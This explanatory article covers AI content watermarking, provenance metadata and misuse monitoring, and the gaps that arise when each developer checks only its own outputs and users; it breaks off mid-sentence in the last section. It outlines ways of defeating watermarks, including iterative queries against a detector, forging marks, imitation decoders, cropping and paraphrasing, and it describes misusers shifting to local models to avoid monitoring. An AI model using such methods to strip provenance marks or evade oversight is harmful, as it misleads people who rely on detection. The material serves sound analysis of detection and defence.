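# The coverage gap when each AI developer polices only its own outputs and users

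## What a developer can police and where its reach ends

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound and video on request. A company that builds such a model or offers it to users is a developer (or provider). Most large developers take some responsibility for their models' output. They mark it so that other people can recognise it later, filter it, and ban users who break the rules.

A company's safeguards apply only to its own models and customers. Content from a rival's model carries the rival's identifying marks or none, and a person who loses an account with one company can open one with another or run a model on their own computer. A safeguard's coverage is the share of all AI-made content, or of all misuse, that it can detect or act on, and the coverage gap is the remainder.

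### Four safeguards and what each one needs

A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself that a matching detector can find. In text, the developer adds it while the model is writing. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at most steps several tokens would be acceptable. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a secret number, the key, singles out some of the acceptable tokens and the system slightly favours them. The text still reads normally. A detector with the same key counts the favoured tokens and, given a long enough passage, can judge whether there are more than chance would produce. In images and sound, the signal is in the pixels or the audio. The best-known example is SynthID, a Google DeepMind system that OpenAI has also adopted.

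So the developer controls both the model that embeds the mark and the key that reveals it. Keeping the key secret is partly a choice. Nemecek and colleagues point out that researchers have designed schemes in which anyone can check for a mark with a public key but cannot forge one. But a public detector would still test only for one key's signal. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, describe watermarking as a collaboration between the provider and whoever does the detecting. If the provider declines to collaborate, there is no mark to detect.

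Provenance metadata is a signed record that travels with a file and describes how the file was made and edited. The main open standard is Content Credentials, which the industry coalition C2PA maintains. According to C2PA, the camera or program that makes the file records what it did, including any use of AI, and adds a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the content. It then signs the record with its private key. Anyone with compatible software can use the matching public key to check that neither the file nor the record has changed since it was signed.

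Here outsiders can read the mark but lack the means to write it. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, signing certificates come from authorities on the coalition's trust list, and a product must pass a conformance and security evaluation before it can get one. A developer can therefore vouch for what its own tools did, but not for a file from a tool that never signed anything. The scheme is voluntary, so such tools can exist. OpenAI also warns that a screenshot or a file conversion can remove the mark.

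The other two safeguards act on use rather than on content. A classifier is a model that sorts requests or outputs into allowed and disallowed. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company runs several classifiers at once alongside its Claude models, each checking for one type of harm during the conversation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to write spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply. This only works if the developer controls the running model, because the classifier has to sit between the user and the answer. Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so whoever runs a copy decides whether to use a classifier.

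Misuse monitoring, in which a developer reviews the account logs from its own service, is slower and covers more. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries for each account, which can expose an automated influence operation whose separate messages look harmless. Investigators also compare an account's behaviour with normal usage and with outside reports of attacks. The developer may issue a warning or, in severe cases, close the account.

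*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to classify. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, but all the accounts were on Anthropic's own services. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, cautions that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid this monitoring. If they do, the trend among banned accounts could differ a good deal from the trend among attackers generally, and Anthropic could not detect the difference from its own logs.

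A developer may lack logs even of its own customers' activity. Many regulated businesses have wanted "zero data retention", under which the developer analyses prompts and responses and then discards them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic's newer arrangement lets customers keep the activity data in their own cloud storage. Automated systems still look for misuse, but the alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them.

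### The output gap

The output gap is AI content that no available detector recognises. Some of it never had a mark, because it came from a model run on someone's own computer or from a provider that chose not to add one. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes that many image tools have little incentive to adopt provenance standards, and that OpenAI's marks do not cover those tools' images. Other content lost its mark in editing, or has an intact mark that the person checking it cannot read.

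The EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, surveyed the detectors available in summer 2026 and found that the tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each dealt with its own company's content. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported that seven of the providers it examined appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the detectors it did find, only one recognised every test image from its own company. About 190 organisations have signed the European Union's voluntary code on marking AI content, yet Nemecek and colleagues found that each provider that watermarks text uses its own scheme and keys, with no shared interface for detection. These systems lack interoperable detection, which would let someone check content for many companies' marks without trying each company's detector in turn.

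A clean result therefore does not show human authorship. *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* (Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess, 2025) explains that such a tool detects only a watermark and cannot distinguish AI-made content from any other kind. *Content provenance*, OpenAI's documentation for its checking service, likewise tells users to treat "not detected" as an absence of evidence, not as proof that a person made the file. The file may come from another company's model or from an OpenAI model that predates the marks.

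A hypothetical example shows how weak the evidence can be. Suppose that half of 20,000 files are AI-made, and that 60% of the AI-made files come from companies whose marks a detector reads. The detector finds 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked files (its false-positive rate).

| Origin of the files | Number | Flagged | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, from a covered company | 6,000 | 5,700 | 300 |
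| AI, from any other source | 4,000 | 4 | 3,996 |
| Human | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 |

A flag is very strong evidence here that a file is AI-made, since 5,704 of the 5,714 flagged files are. A clean result lowers the chance that a file is AI-made only from 50% to about 30%, because 4,296 of the 14,286 clean files are AI-made. If 95% of the AI-made files came from covered companies, a clean result would lower the chance to about 9%.

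The general relation is short if one ignores the tiny false-positive rate. Let *p* be the share of files that are AI-made, *c* the share of those that come from covered companies, and *s* the share of covered files that the detector finds. The chance that a clean file is AI-made is then

*p*(1 − *cs*) / (1 − *pcs*).

Coverage and detector quality affect the result only through their product, *cs*. A flawless detector with 60% coverage would still leave the chance at about 29%, hardly better than before, because nearly all the misses come from companies that the detector does not cover. The calculation also assumes that the files are a random draw. Someone who intends to deceive can choose an uncovered tool or strip the mark, so effective coverage of such people's files is lower than market share would suggest.

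One way to detect content from other developers' models is to look for statistical traces of machine production instead of marks. Nvidia's video detector does this, so it is not tied to any one developer's models, though the EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version. But developers train models to produce content that is statistically hard to tell from human work, and Susser and colleagues observe that these detectors depend on imperfections in that training. OpenAI withdrew a text detector of this type in 2023 because of its low accuracy.

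### The user gap

The user gap is misuse that no single company sees in full, or that continues elsewhere after a ban. Displacement is when blocked or banned users move to another provider or to a model they run themselves.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, already under way. Other material from this user mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese open-weight models, running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI banned the account. Its safeguard had kept ChatGPT from helping to plan the campaign, but the campaign went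 ahead anyway. OpenAI might never have connected the original request to the campaign if the user had not returned for help with editing.

Misuse can also be spread over several services from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding threat actors who appeared to use more than one model. For instance, an influence operation of probable Russian origin had ChatGPT write video prompts, apparently for use with other models. A developer in that position can see the prompts but not the videos that another company's model generates from them.

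It is hard to say how much misuse has already moved out of developers' sight. Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), a blog post from June of that year, predicted that within a year threat actors would run their models locally and this kind of visibility would disappear. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and surveillance of dissidents, so plenty of serious misusers still use hosted models. But these cases don't show how many others have switched to local models, and the prediction may be half right.

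As a second illustration, suppose three providers stop 90%, 90% and 20% of the misuse attempted on their services. If misusers are spread evenly across the three, the providers together stop about 67% of it. That total falls in proportion to the share of misusers at the two stricter providers who switch to the weakest one. If half of them switch, it drops to about 43%, and if all of them do, it drops to 20%.

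Further effort by the strict providers does little about this. If both raise their rate from 90% to 99%, the total in the even case rises to about 73%, but it stays at 20% if everyone has moved to the weakest provider. Raising the weakest provider's rate from 20% to 50% instead lifts the even case to about 77% and the worst case to 50%. The example is too pessimistic to the extent that some people give up when a provider turns them away. The actual total depends on how many misusers move, which only evidence can establish.

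### Proposed remedies

Proposals for narrowing the two gaps fall into three groups. Under shared standards, developers would mark their content so that a common detector could recognize it. Information sharing would let one developer act on what another has found, and Anthropic already shares some intelligence with authorities and industry partners. Regulation would impose the same duties on every provider in a market, including those that would never adopt them voluntarily.

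Sceptics argue that developers are the wrong place to concentrate the effort. They would focus it on social networks and similar platforms, where people post and spread content regardless of who made it, and on other points that all content has to pass. The Takaichi campaign offers some support for this view. By the user's own account in the OpenAI report, platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's social media accounts in the first few days.

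## A watermark for images, video and sound that several companies now share

SynthID began as Google's watermark for its own images, and other companies later adopted it. According to PPC Land, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced it in August 2023 as a trial for a limited group of cloud customers who used Imagen, Google's image generator. DeepMind added versions for text and video in May 2024.

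### How other companies came to use it

The first outside partner was the chipmaker Nvidia. Google's May 2025 announcement, *SynthID Detector*, describes an arrangement to mark videos from a preview version of Nvidia's Cosmos models. Google also opened a detection website to early testers at that time, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers.

A year later, on 19 May 2026, OpenAI adopted Google's watermark. This mattered more because OpenAI is one of Google's main competitors. OpenAI had attached Content Credentials to its images since 2024. It had also announced an invisible watermark for them, but Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) noted in *SynthID-Image* that it had still not released one by October 2025. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the two methods complement each other, because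 a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, while metadata such as Content Credentials can hold more information. The company started with images from ChatGPT, its programming interface (API) and its coding tool Codex, and added audio at the end of July.

By then the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs had also signed up, according to InfoQ (2026). In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) named Apple as another partner. That autumn, Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* still listed detection of Apple's content as coming "soon".

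Google's count of watermarked items has grown quickly. It was over 20 billion in November 2025 (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). By May 2026 it was more than 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). In October it passed 180 billion images and videos (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*). The last two figures imply that the companies marked roughly half a billion files a day between May and October.

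Earlier totals are harder to compare with these because Gowal and colleagues counted individual video frames in their figure of ten billion, and even a short clip has hundreds of frames. None of the totals measures coverage, which would also require a count of the AI-made files without a SynthID mark.

### How the mark gets into an image and how a detector finds it

SynthID's image watermark works on images from any model. It is added after the image is generated, as a last step before the user receives it, whereas the usual kind of text watermark has to be added while the model is writing. Gowal and colleagues chose this design for images partly so that a single mark could cover all of Google's present and future generators. The design also makes adoption easier for other companies, which can add the mark without altering their models or revealing to Google how those models work.

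The system has two neural networks, which DeepMind trains for opposite ends of the job. The encoder takes an image and returns a copy with very small changes to the pixels. The decoder takes an image and produces a score, which should be high if the image has been through the encoder and low if it has not. In outline, training repeats four steps:

1. The encoder marks an image *x*. The marked copy, *f*(*x*), has to look almost the same as the original.
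2. The training program applies random everyday changes, *τ*, such as cropping, rotation or compression, to marked and unmarked images.
3. The decoder, *g*, classifies the results. The right answer is +1 for a marked image and −1 for an unmarked one.
4. The program adjusts the networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes.

Written as a formula, the aim is to find the *f* and *g* that minimise

E[ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), −1)], subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

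E is the average over images and changes, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong classification. The function *d* measures how different two images look, and ε is the largest difference the designers will accept. A larger ε permits a stronger mark that survives more editing, but people can see the mark if ε is too large.

After training, the engineers run the decoder on a large set of unmarked images and set a score threshold that only a tolerable share of them, for instance 0.1%, exceed. When the decoder checks a file, a score above the threshold counts as a detection. The decoder needs neither the original image nor the prompt that produced it.

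This training also means that the detector can identify only the watermark, not AI-generated images in general. The marked and unmarked examples come from the same pool of images, so the only consistent difference between the two groups is the encoder's changes, and an artificial look does not distinguish them. A picture from a generator that does not use SynthID belongs in the −1 class, as an ordinary photograph does.

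The watermark can also hold a payload, a string of bits that the decoder recovers separately from detecting whether a mark is present. The payload is 136 bits long in the version for partners. Gowal and colleagues explain that payloads make it possible to distinguish between customers who share a watermarking system, so Google can offer one mark to several companies and still tell their files apart.

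For audio, the encoder puts the signal in the waveform. Video combines the two methods, with a mark in each frame and another in the soundtrack. PPC Land points out that Google's Gemini assistant can therefore report a mark in the sound between ten and twenty seconds and none in the pictures.

### How well the mark survives editing

The main published evidence is DeepMind's own test of SynthID-O, the partner version, against seven other watermarking models. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common kinds of change to 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They ran the test once with each change at a random strength and once at its most severe setting. To make the comparison fair, they set each model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images on average under the severe changes.

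SynthID-O found 99.72% of the marked images after the severe changes. The next best method, a model called WAM from Meta's research group, found 83.37%. At random strengths the figures were 99.98% and 90.62%. The averages conceal large differences between types of edit:

| Severe changes | SynthID-O | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.00% | 84.00% |
| Spatial changes | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100.00% |
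| Overlaid text or logos | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Image quality | 99.99% | 99.38% |
| Several changes combined | 98.06% | 55.96% |
| **All changes** | **99.72%** | **83.37%** |

WAM did about as well as SynthID-O on noise, overlays and image quality, but worse on colour, spatial changes and especially combinations of changes. Combinations probably matter most in practice, since someone who reposts a picture may crop it, add a caption and let the app compress it. Another model, StegaStamp, found every marked image after severe noise but only about 15% after severe spatial changes. It also left the most visible traces. Human raters looked for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures and found that SynthID-O added the fewest.

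These are very good results, but "worst case" here means ordinary edits at their harshest setting, averaged over all of them, not deliberate attempts to remove the mark. DeepMind chose the edits and had trained SynthID to withstand a wide range of such changes. The rival models ran at their default settings, and most of them work internally on smaller images than SynthID-O does. A competitor's test might well show a smaller lead.

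The 99.72% also covers only images marked by the encoder. These images did not have to be AI-made, since ImageNet consists largely of ordinary photographs. The figure therefore does not apply to AI-made images without the mark.

Less formal evidence shows some of the limits. The EBU found that Google's detector failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image, and notes that internet users have built tools that they say remove SynthID marks.

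### A common detector, five months after the common mark

After OpenAI adopted SynthID, someone with a suspicious picture at first still had to check it with both Google and OpenAI, even though the two companies used the same technology. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that Gemini recognises only content from Google's own tools, although other companies have begun to use the watermark. OpenAI's website likewise recognised only content from OpenAI's tools.

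Google opened its detector to the public in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site finds watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Gemini still detects only Google's content, and OpenAI's site only OpenAI's (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). This restriction does not come from the watermark itself, since the new site can detect marks from all four companies.

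The user uploads an image, video or audio file and learns whether the detector found a watermark. For video and audio, the site shows which segments have one. A positive result means that AI probably generated or edited the file, so a real photograph retouched with a Google tool can also test positive. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, quotes the site's warning that it "is not a general AI detector". Rijo found no accuracy rates in the site's documents, which say that in very rare cases the system flags a file that never had a watermark.

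The four companies on the new site are a small part of the market by number. Of the thirteen providers Indicator examined in August 2026, only Google and OpenAI are on the site. The other eleven included Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney, Mistral, Grok and Suno, as well as ElevenLabs, which had agreed to use SynthID but was not yet named on the site. The share of AI-made files that the site covers could be much higher than two in thirteen, given how many people use Google's and OpenAI's generators.

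### The detectors that remain separate

Other large companies have their own marks and checking tools. The table draws on the EBU's survey and OpenAI's description of its checker.

| Detector | What it looks for | Media |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI's checker | SynthID marks and Content Credentials from OpenAI | Images, audio, PDFs |
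| Meta's checker | Content Seal marks from Meta | Images, video, audio |
| TikTok's checker | Watermarks and C2PA metadata from ByteDance's tools | Images, video |
| Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector | Statistical traces of AI generation | Video |

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, released a preview of its tool in summer 2026. It covers content from TikTok and from ByteDance's editing and image apps, including CapCut and Dreamina. TikTok already labels most such content on its own service, so the public tool is mainly useful for files found elsewhere.

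Meta developed a separate watermark, Content Seal, and uses it on pictures from its Muse Image model. When Meta previewed its detector in July 2026, it promised that the tool could recognise these pictures even after editing, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*. Reuters tested the detector on 40 Muse Image pictures. It verified all the originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size, GDN Online reported.

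That is 22 of 40 pictures, a sample so small that the true failure rate for crops of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Even 40% would be a serious weakness, since people often crop pictures. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Siwei Lyu, who had not evaluated the tool, said in University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (2026) that how much cropping, resizing or compression weakens a watermark depends on the watermark's design.

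Meta's 55% failure rate can't be compared directly with SynthID-O's near-perfect score for spatial changes, because Reuters and DeepMind used different pictures and edits, and DeepMind was testing its own product. DeepMind's comparison included a Meta model, WAM, but that is a research release and not necessarily the system behind Content Seal. An independent test of both companies' deployed detectors on the same edits would allow a fair comparison.

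Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector works without a watermark by analysing statistical patterns that often appear in AI-made video, including some in the frequencies of the image. It scores each frame and then estimates the probability that the whole video is synthetic. Nvidia also marks its Cosmos videos with SynthID.

It is hard to know how much to trust the result. Nvidia says the patterns survive compression and re-encoding, but the EBU, whose own trial was inconclusive, gives no error rates. The false-positive rate matters especially for the newsrooms that Nvidia hopes to serve. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 clips, of which 50 are AI-made. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones, it would produce about 48 false alarms, almost as many as there are AI-made clips to find.

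Gowal and colleagues, who build watermarks professionally and so are not neutral, consider such detectors generally less reliable than watermarks. They add that even a perfect detector of this type might not reveal which company's model made the file, whereas a watermark's payload can.

### Should one company's watermark become the standard?

The strongest practical argument for SynthID is that it already exists and works. OpenAI had no released image watermark and adopted a tested one without waiting for an industry committee. Other companies could do the same because the encoder works independently of the generator. A shared watermark also avoids the false positives that add up across separate detectors. If someone runs a file through thirteen detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked files, and their errors are independent, about 1.3% of unmarked files will set off at least one.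 Gowal and colleagues add that many different watermarks would require many detectors or a special one trained to recognise them all.

Adding partners would also help more than improving the detector. In the earlier hypothetical collection, with 60% coverage and a detector that finds 83.37% of marked files, a file with no detected watermark has about a 33% chance of being AI-made. Switching to a detector that finds 99.72% lowers that chance to 29%, while keeping the weaker detector and raising coverage to 80% lowers it to 25%.

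The objection is that everyone who relies on the mark depends on Google, which controls the public detector and sets the terms for using it. Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and Google confirmed to Simons that there was no other option. Rijo reports that the site imposes daily limits and forbids bulk checking by software. It deletes uploads after returning a result but keeps a digital signature of each for 24 hours. A journalist who wants to check a leaked photograph therefore has to send it to Google from a personal or company account, which some will be reluctant to do.

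The ban on bulk checking is the most important of these terms because it rules out the most important use, which is scanning content across whole platforms. Gowal and colleagues expected decoders eventually to check most of the content that people share on the web, including on social media and in search results. That would require far more checks than the million or so that people now request each day, according to Google, while the number of marked files grows by roughly half a billion a day. A social network that wanted to scan every upload for SynthID would need a separate agreement with Google, which also runs YouTube and may be its competitor.

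Google's researchers have a reasonable security argument for restricting access to the detector. Anyone who can query it without limit can use it to defeat the watermark. An attacker might slightly change a marked image, check whether the detector still recognises it, and repeat this until it does not. The same method can add a false mark to a real photograph in order to discredit it. An attacker could also train an imitation of the decoder on a large number of results, then experiment on that copy without limit. Caps on queries make these attacks slower and harder. Gowal and colleagues aim to make such attacks impractical at scale, but do not claim to prevent them altogether.

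OpenAI places similar restrictions on its own checker. It applies strict rate limits to its API, prohibits repeated queries aimed at removing or evading a watermark, and invites organisations to apply for higher limits. Any company whose detector has to stay secret would be likely to impose such restrictions, so Google's are probably not just an attempt to protect its position. But for a shared watermark, Google largely decides which outsiders get an exception.

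Publishing the decoder would remove this dependence but would make the watermark much weaker. Attackers with their own copy could work out directly which small changes erase the mark, and Gowal and colleagues describe removal as particularly easy in that situation. Google has released its text watermark as open-source software but has kept the image system closed.

Sharing the mark creates a further risk, because a successful attack on it could affect several companies' content at once. Partners who run the encoder have both the original and the marked version of each image, and leaked pairs make an attack considerably easier. Google could not simply replace a broken watermark, because billions of files with the old mark would still be in circulation and the detector would have to keep recognising them. Separate watermarks would limit the damage better, though each would need a team able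 to build and defend it.

One possible solution is a watermark that anyone can check but only its owner can create. Gowal and colleagues propose putting a cryptographic signature in the payload but leave this to future work. They expect it to require larger payloads, which are harder to hide in an image and to recover after editing. OpenAI's response to the EU's marking code says that interoperability still needs significant work, and the EU has set a deadline for interoperable detection. Meanwhile, an independent body could run the existing detector and decide who gets bulk access. The decoder would remain secret, but a company that competes with many of the applicants would no longer decide who gets access.

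## Text from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT: separate watermarks, separate detectors

Google's public detector covers images, video and audio. The public has no comparable tool for text from Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT, although all three developers have begun to watermark at least some of it. Plain text has no place for signed metadata, so a watermark is the only mark that can remain once someone pastes a passage into an email or a web page.

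OpenAI adopted Google's watermarking system for images, but the companies use different systems for text. *TextSeal2* (2026), a paper by Meta researchers, lists four deployed or released text systems: SynthID-Text in Gemini, a watermark in Claude, textGrain at OpenAI and Meta's own TextSeal. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, but Anthropic uses its own key, so a detector with Google's key would not find the watermark in Claude's text.

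### How a key leaves a pattern in the words

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) illustrates the method with a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number determines which is chosen. With the watermark, the key and the few words before the gap determine the choice.

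SynthID-Text does this with a tournament:

1. The model calculates its usual probabilities for the next token, and the system draws several candidates from them. A likely token can come up more than once.
2. A formula combines the key, the preceding tokens and each candidate to give that candidate a score. The scores look random to anyone without the key.
3. The candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher score advances, and chance decides ties.
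4. The winner of the last round becomes the next token, and the process starts again with new scores.

Suppose that "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance, that scores are either 0 or 1, and that there is a single round between two candidates. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, then "grey" can win only if both draws are "grey", which happens a quarter of the time. There are four equally likely combinations of scores:

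| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Chance of "overcast" | Average score of the chosen word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| **Average** | | **50%** | **0.625** |

Because the scores change with the preceding words, the model still picks "overcast" half the time over many sentences. Researchers call such a watermark non-distortionary. Marked text has a higher average score, 0.625 compared with 0.5 for text written without the key.

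Without running the model, the detector uses the key to recalculate the score of every token in a passage, averages the scores and compares the average with a threshold. If a passage had 200 choices like this one, a threshold of about 0.58 would wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages and catch about 89% of marked ones. With only 50 such choices, a threshold with the same false-positive rate would catch about a quarter of marked passages. The real system has more rounds, each with its own scores, so it gets more evidence from each token.

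### Why predictable text carries little signal

The scores make a difference only when the two candidates are different words. If *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th possible word, the chance of drawing two different ones is 1 − Σ*pᵢ*². In the one-round example, the average score of marked text is therefore

½ + ¼(1 − Σ*pᵢ*²).

With two equally likely words this gives 0.625, as in the table. If one word has a 99% chance and the other has 1%, it gives about 0.505, so the excess over 0.5 is about 25 times smaller. Because random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of words, the detector would need a passage more than 600 times as long to reach the same statistical confidence.

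A watermark can't be added where only one word is correct. Anthropic's example is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which only "Mathematica" is correct. Code has many such points because changing one symbol may break a program, though a model has more freedom in comments written for human readers. Proofreading also leaves little signal, because if Claude corrects only the grammar of someone's essay, the mark can exist only in the corrections.

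A company can therefore watermark every answer and still be unable to recognise many of them, so its coverage is incomplete even for its own output.

### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI mark

The three deployments differ in reach and method. The table draws on Nemecek and colleagues for Gemini, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* for Claude, and Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) for OpenAI.

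| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | SynthID-Text | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Start | 2024 | August 2026 | Announced in October 2026 |
| Coverage | Consumer Gemini products | Supported Claude models worldwide, including through the API and three cloud partners | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU; selected API models worldwide if the customer opts in |
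| Detector access | No public tool for Gemini's text | Private preview for eligible organisations | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Stated limits | Paraphrasing and translation weaken the mark | Very short, heavily edited or translated text may show no mark | Detection is weaker for short, edited or mathematical text |

Google has published the method and code for SynthID-Text, so other developers can use it with their own keys, but this does not let them check Gemini's text. The released detector returns one of three results: watermarked, not watermarked, or uncertain for borderline scores.

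Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act but applies it everywhere because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. Users cannot turn it off. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* argued in August that the coverage was narrower than the reporting suggested. Coverage has since widened, and by early December Anthropic listed 19 models with text watermarks, some as old as Claude Opus 3. Anthropic warns that six of the older models may not mark text reliably under certain non-default settings.

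OpenAI decided against a global default. Rijo reports that the company told customers the regional approach gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". This leaves a large gap, since unmarked text that a ChatGPT user generates in Brazil, for example, can easily be posted in France.

Organisations eligible for Anthropic's detector include regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools. Some businesses also qualify if they need to check their own Claude output for legal reasons. OpenAI decides on applications for its detector case by case. The tool reports whether a passage has an OpenAI watermark but reveals nothing about the user or the conversation.

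A positive result from Anthropic's detector can show that Claude was probably involved in a text, but not who had the ideas or wrote the first draft. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press office might use Claude only to tidy or translate a press release, and the release could still carry an AI signature. According to Anthropic, light corrections may be too few to detect, but a translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout because Claude chose every word.

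Some users also suspected that the watermark secretly identifies them. Anthropic denies this, and the published SynthID-Text method embeds no information about the user. But Nemecek and colleagues note that a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text by finding which key matches. An outsider could not tell whether a company was using separate keys or a single shared one, so for now users have to rely on the company's denial.

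### Why OpenAI waited, and what it eventually built

OpenAI could have started earlier. In August 2024, The Verge reported in *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* that the company had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year but was divided over releasing them. Some ChatGPT users had said they would use the product less if it marked their text.

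The company gave different reasons publicly. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* mentions the risk that people would circumvent the watermark and the possible effects on non-native English speakers. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI was concerned that detection would burden these writers more because they rely more on AI for help with their English. OpenAI also worried that, at ChatGPT's scale, even a low false-positive rate would lead to many wrong accusations.

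These concerns were reasonable, and none has gone away. A company risks losing customers if it marks its text and its rivals don't. This commercial worry had some basis, as the business press reported that users were cancelling Claude subscriptions in protest after Anthropic's announcement in August 2026. For OpenAI, the law changed, but OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

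If a fixed key always settles a model's choices, the model tends to give similar answers when it receives the same question twice. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) explains how OpenAI's textGrain limits this side effect. The key divides the vocabulary at random into blocks and assigns random scores that steer the model towards some blocks. A budget, β, limits the key's influence on each choice to a fraction of that choice's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. At β = 0 there is no watermark, and a larger β makes the watermark stronger but leaves less natural variety.

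Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that, in its default form, textGrain is harder to detect after editing than two older methods, Gumbel-max and maximal coupling. They consider a text of *n* tokens in which the share that still carries the watermark falls in proportion to *n*^(−*p*). The uncertainty of each choice, meaning the chance that the next token is not the likeliest one, falls in proportion to *n*^(−*q*). A larger *p* thus means heavier editing, and a larger *q* means more predictable text. As texts grow longer, a detector can reliably find textGrain if

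2*p* + 2*q* < 1,

whereas the condition for the older methods is 2*p* + *q* < 1.

If *q* is 0, the two conditions are the same. If *q* is 0.4, *p* has to be below 0.1 for textGrain but only below 0.3 for the others. OpenAI's design is thus at a disadvantage on predictable text, which is already the hardest to mark. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a toy watermark that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and remains detectable in a case where textGrain is not, so preserving variety does not make this disadvantage unavoidable.

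The theorem describes very long texts and gives no detection rate for an ordinary email. It also does not show that OpenAI should have chosen SynthID-Text, which is not one of the two methods it compares. OpenAI reported that textGrain did at least as well as the alternatives it tested, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for those tests. *TextSeal2*, a paper from its competitor Meta, offers some support. It found that textGrain detected the most marked text for a given level of variety among the methods compared, though it slowed generation.

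OpenAI published detection rates for textGrain. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. The rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

### An outside test of the published method

Nobody outside the companies can run a full test on the deployed systems, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text in September 2026. They gave two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems each. For every question they generated a watermarked answer, an unwatermarked answer from the same random starting number, and a second unwatermarked answer from a different starting number to show how much two unwatermarked answers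 differ.

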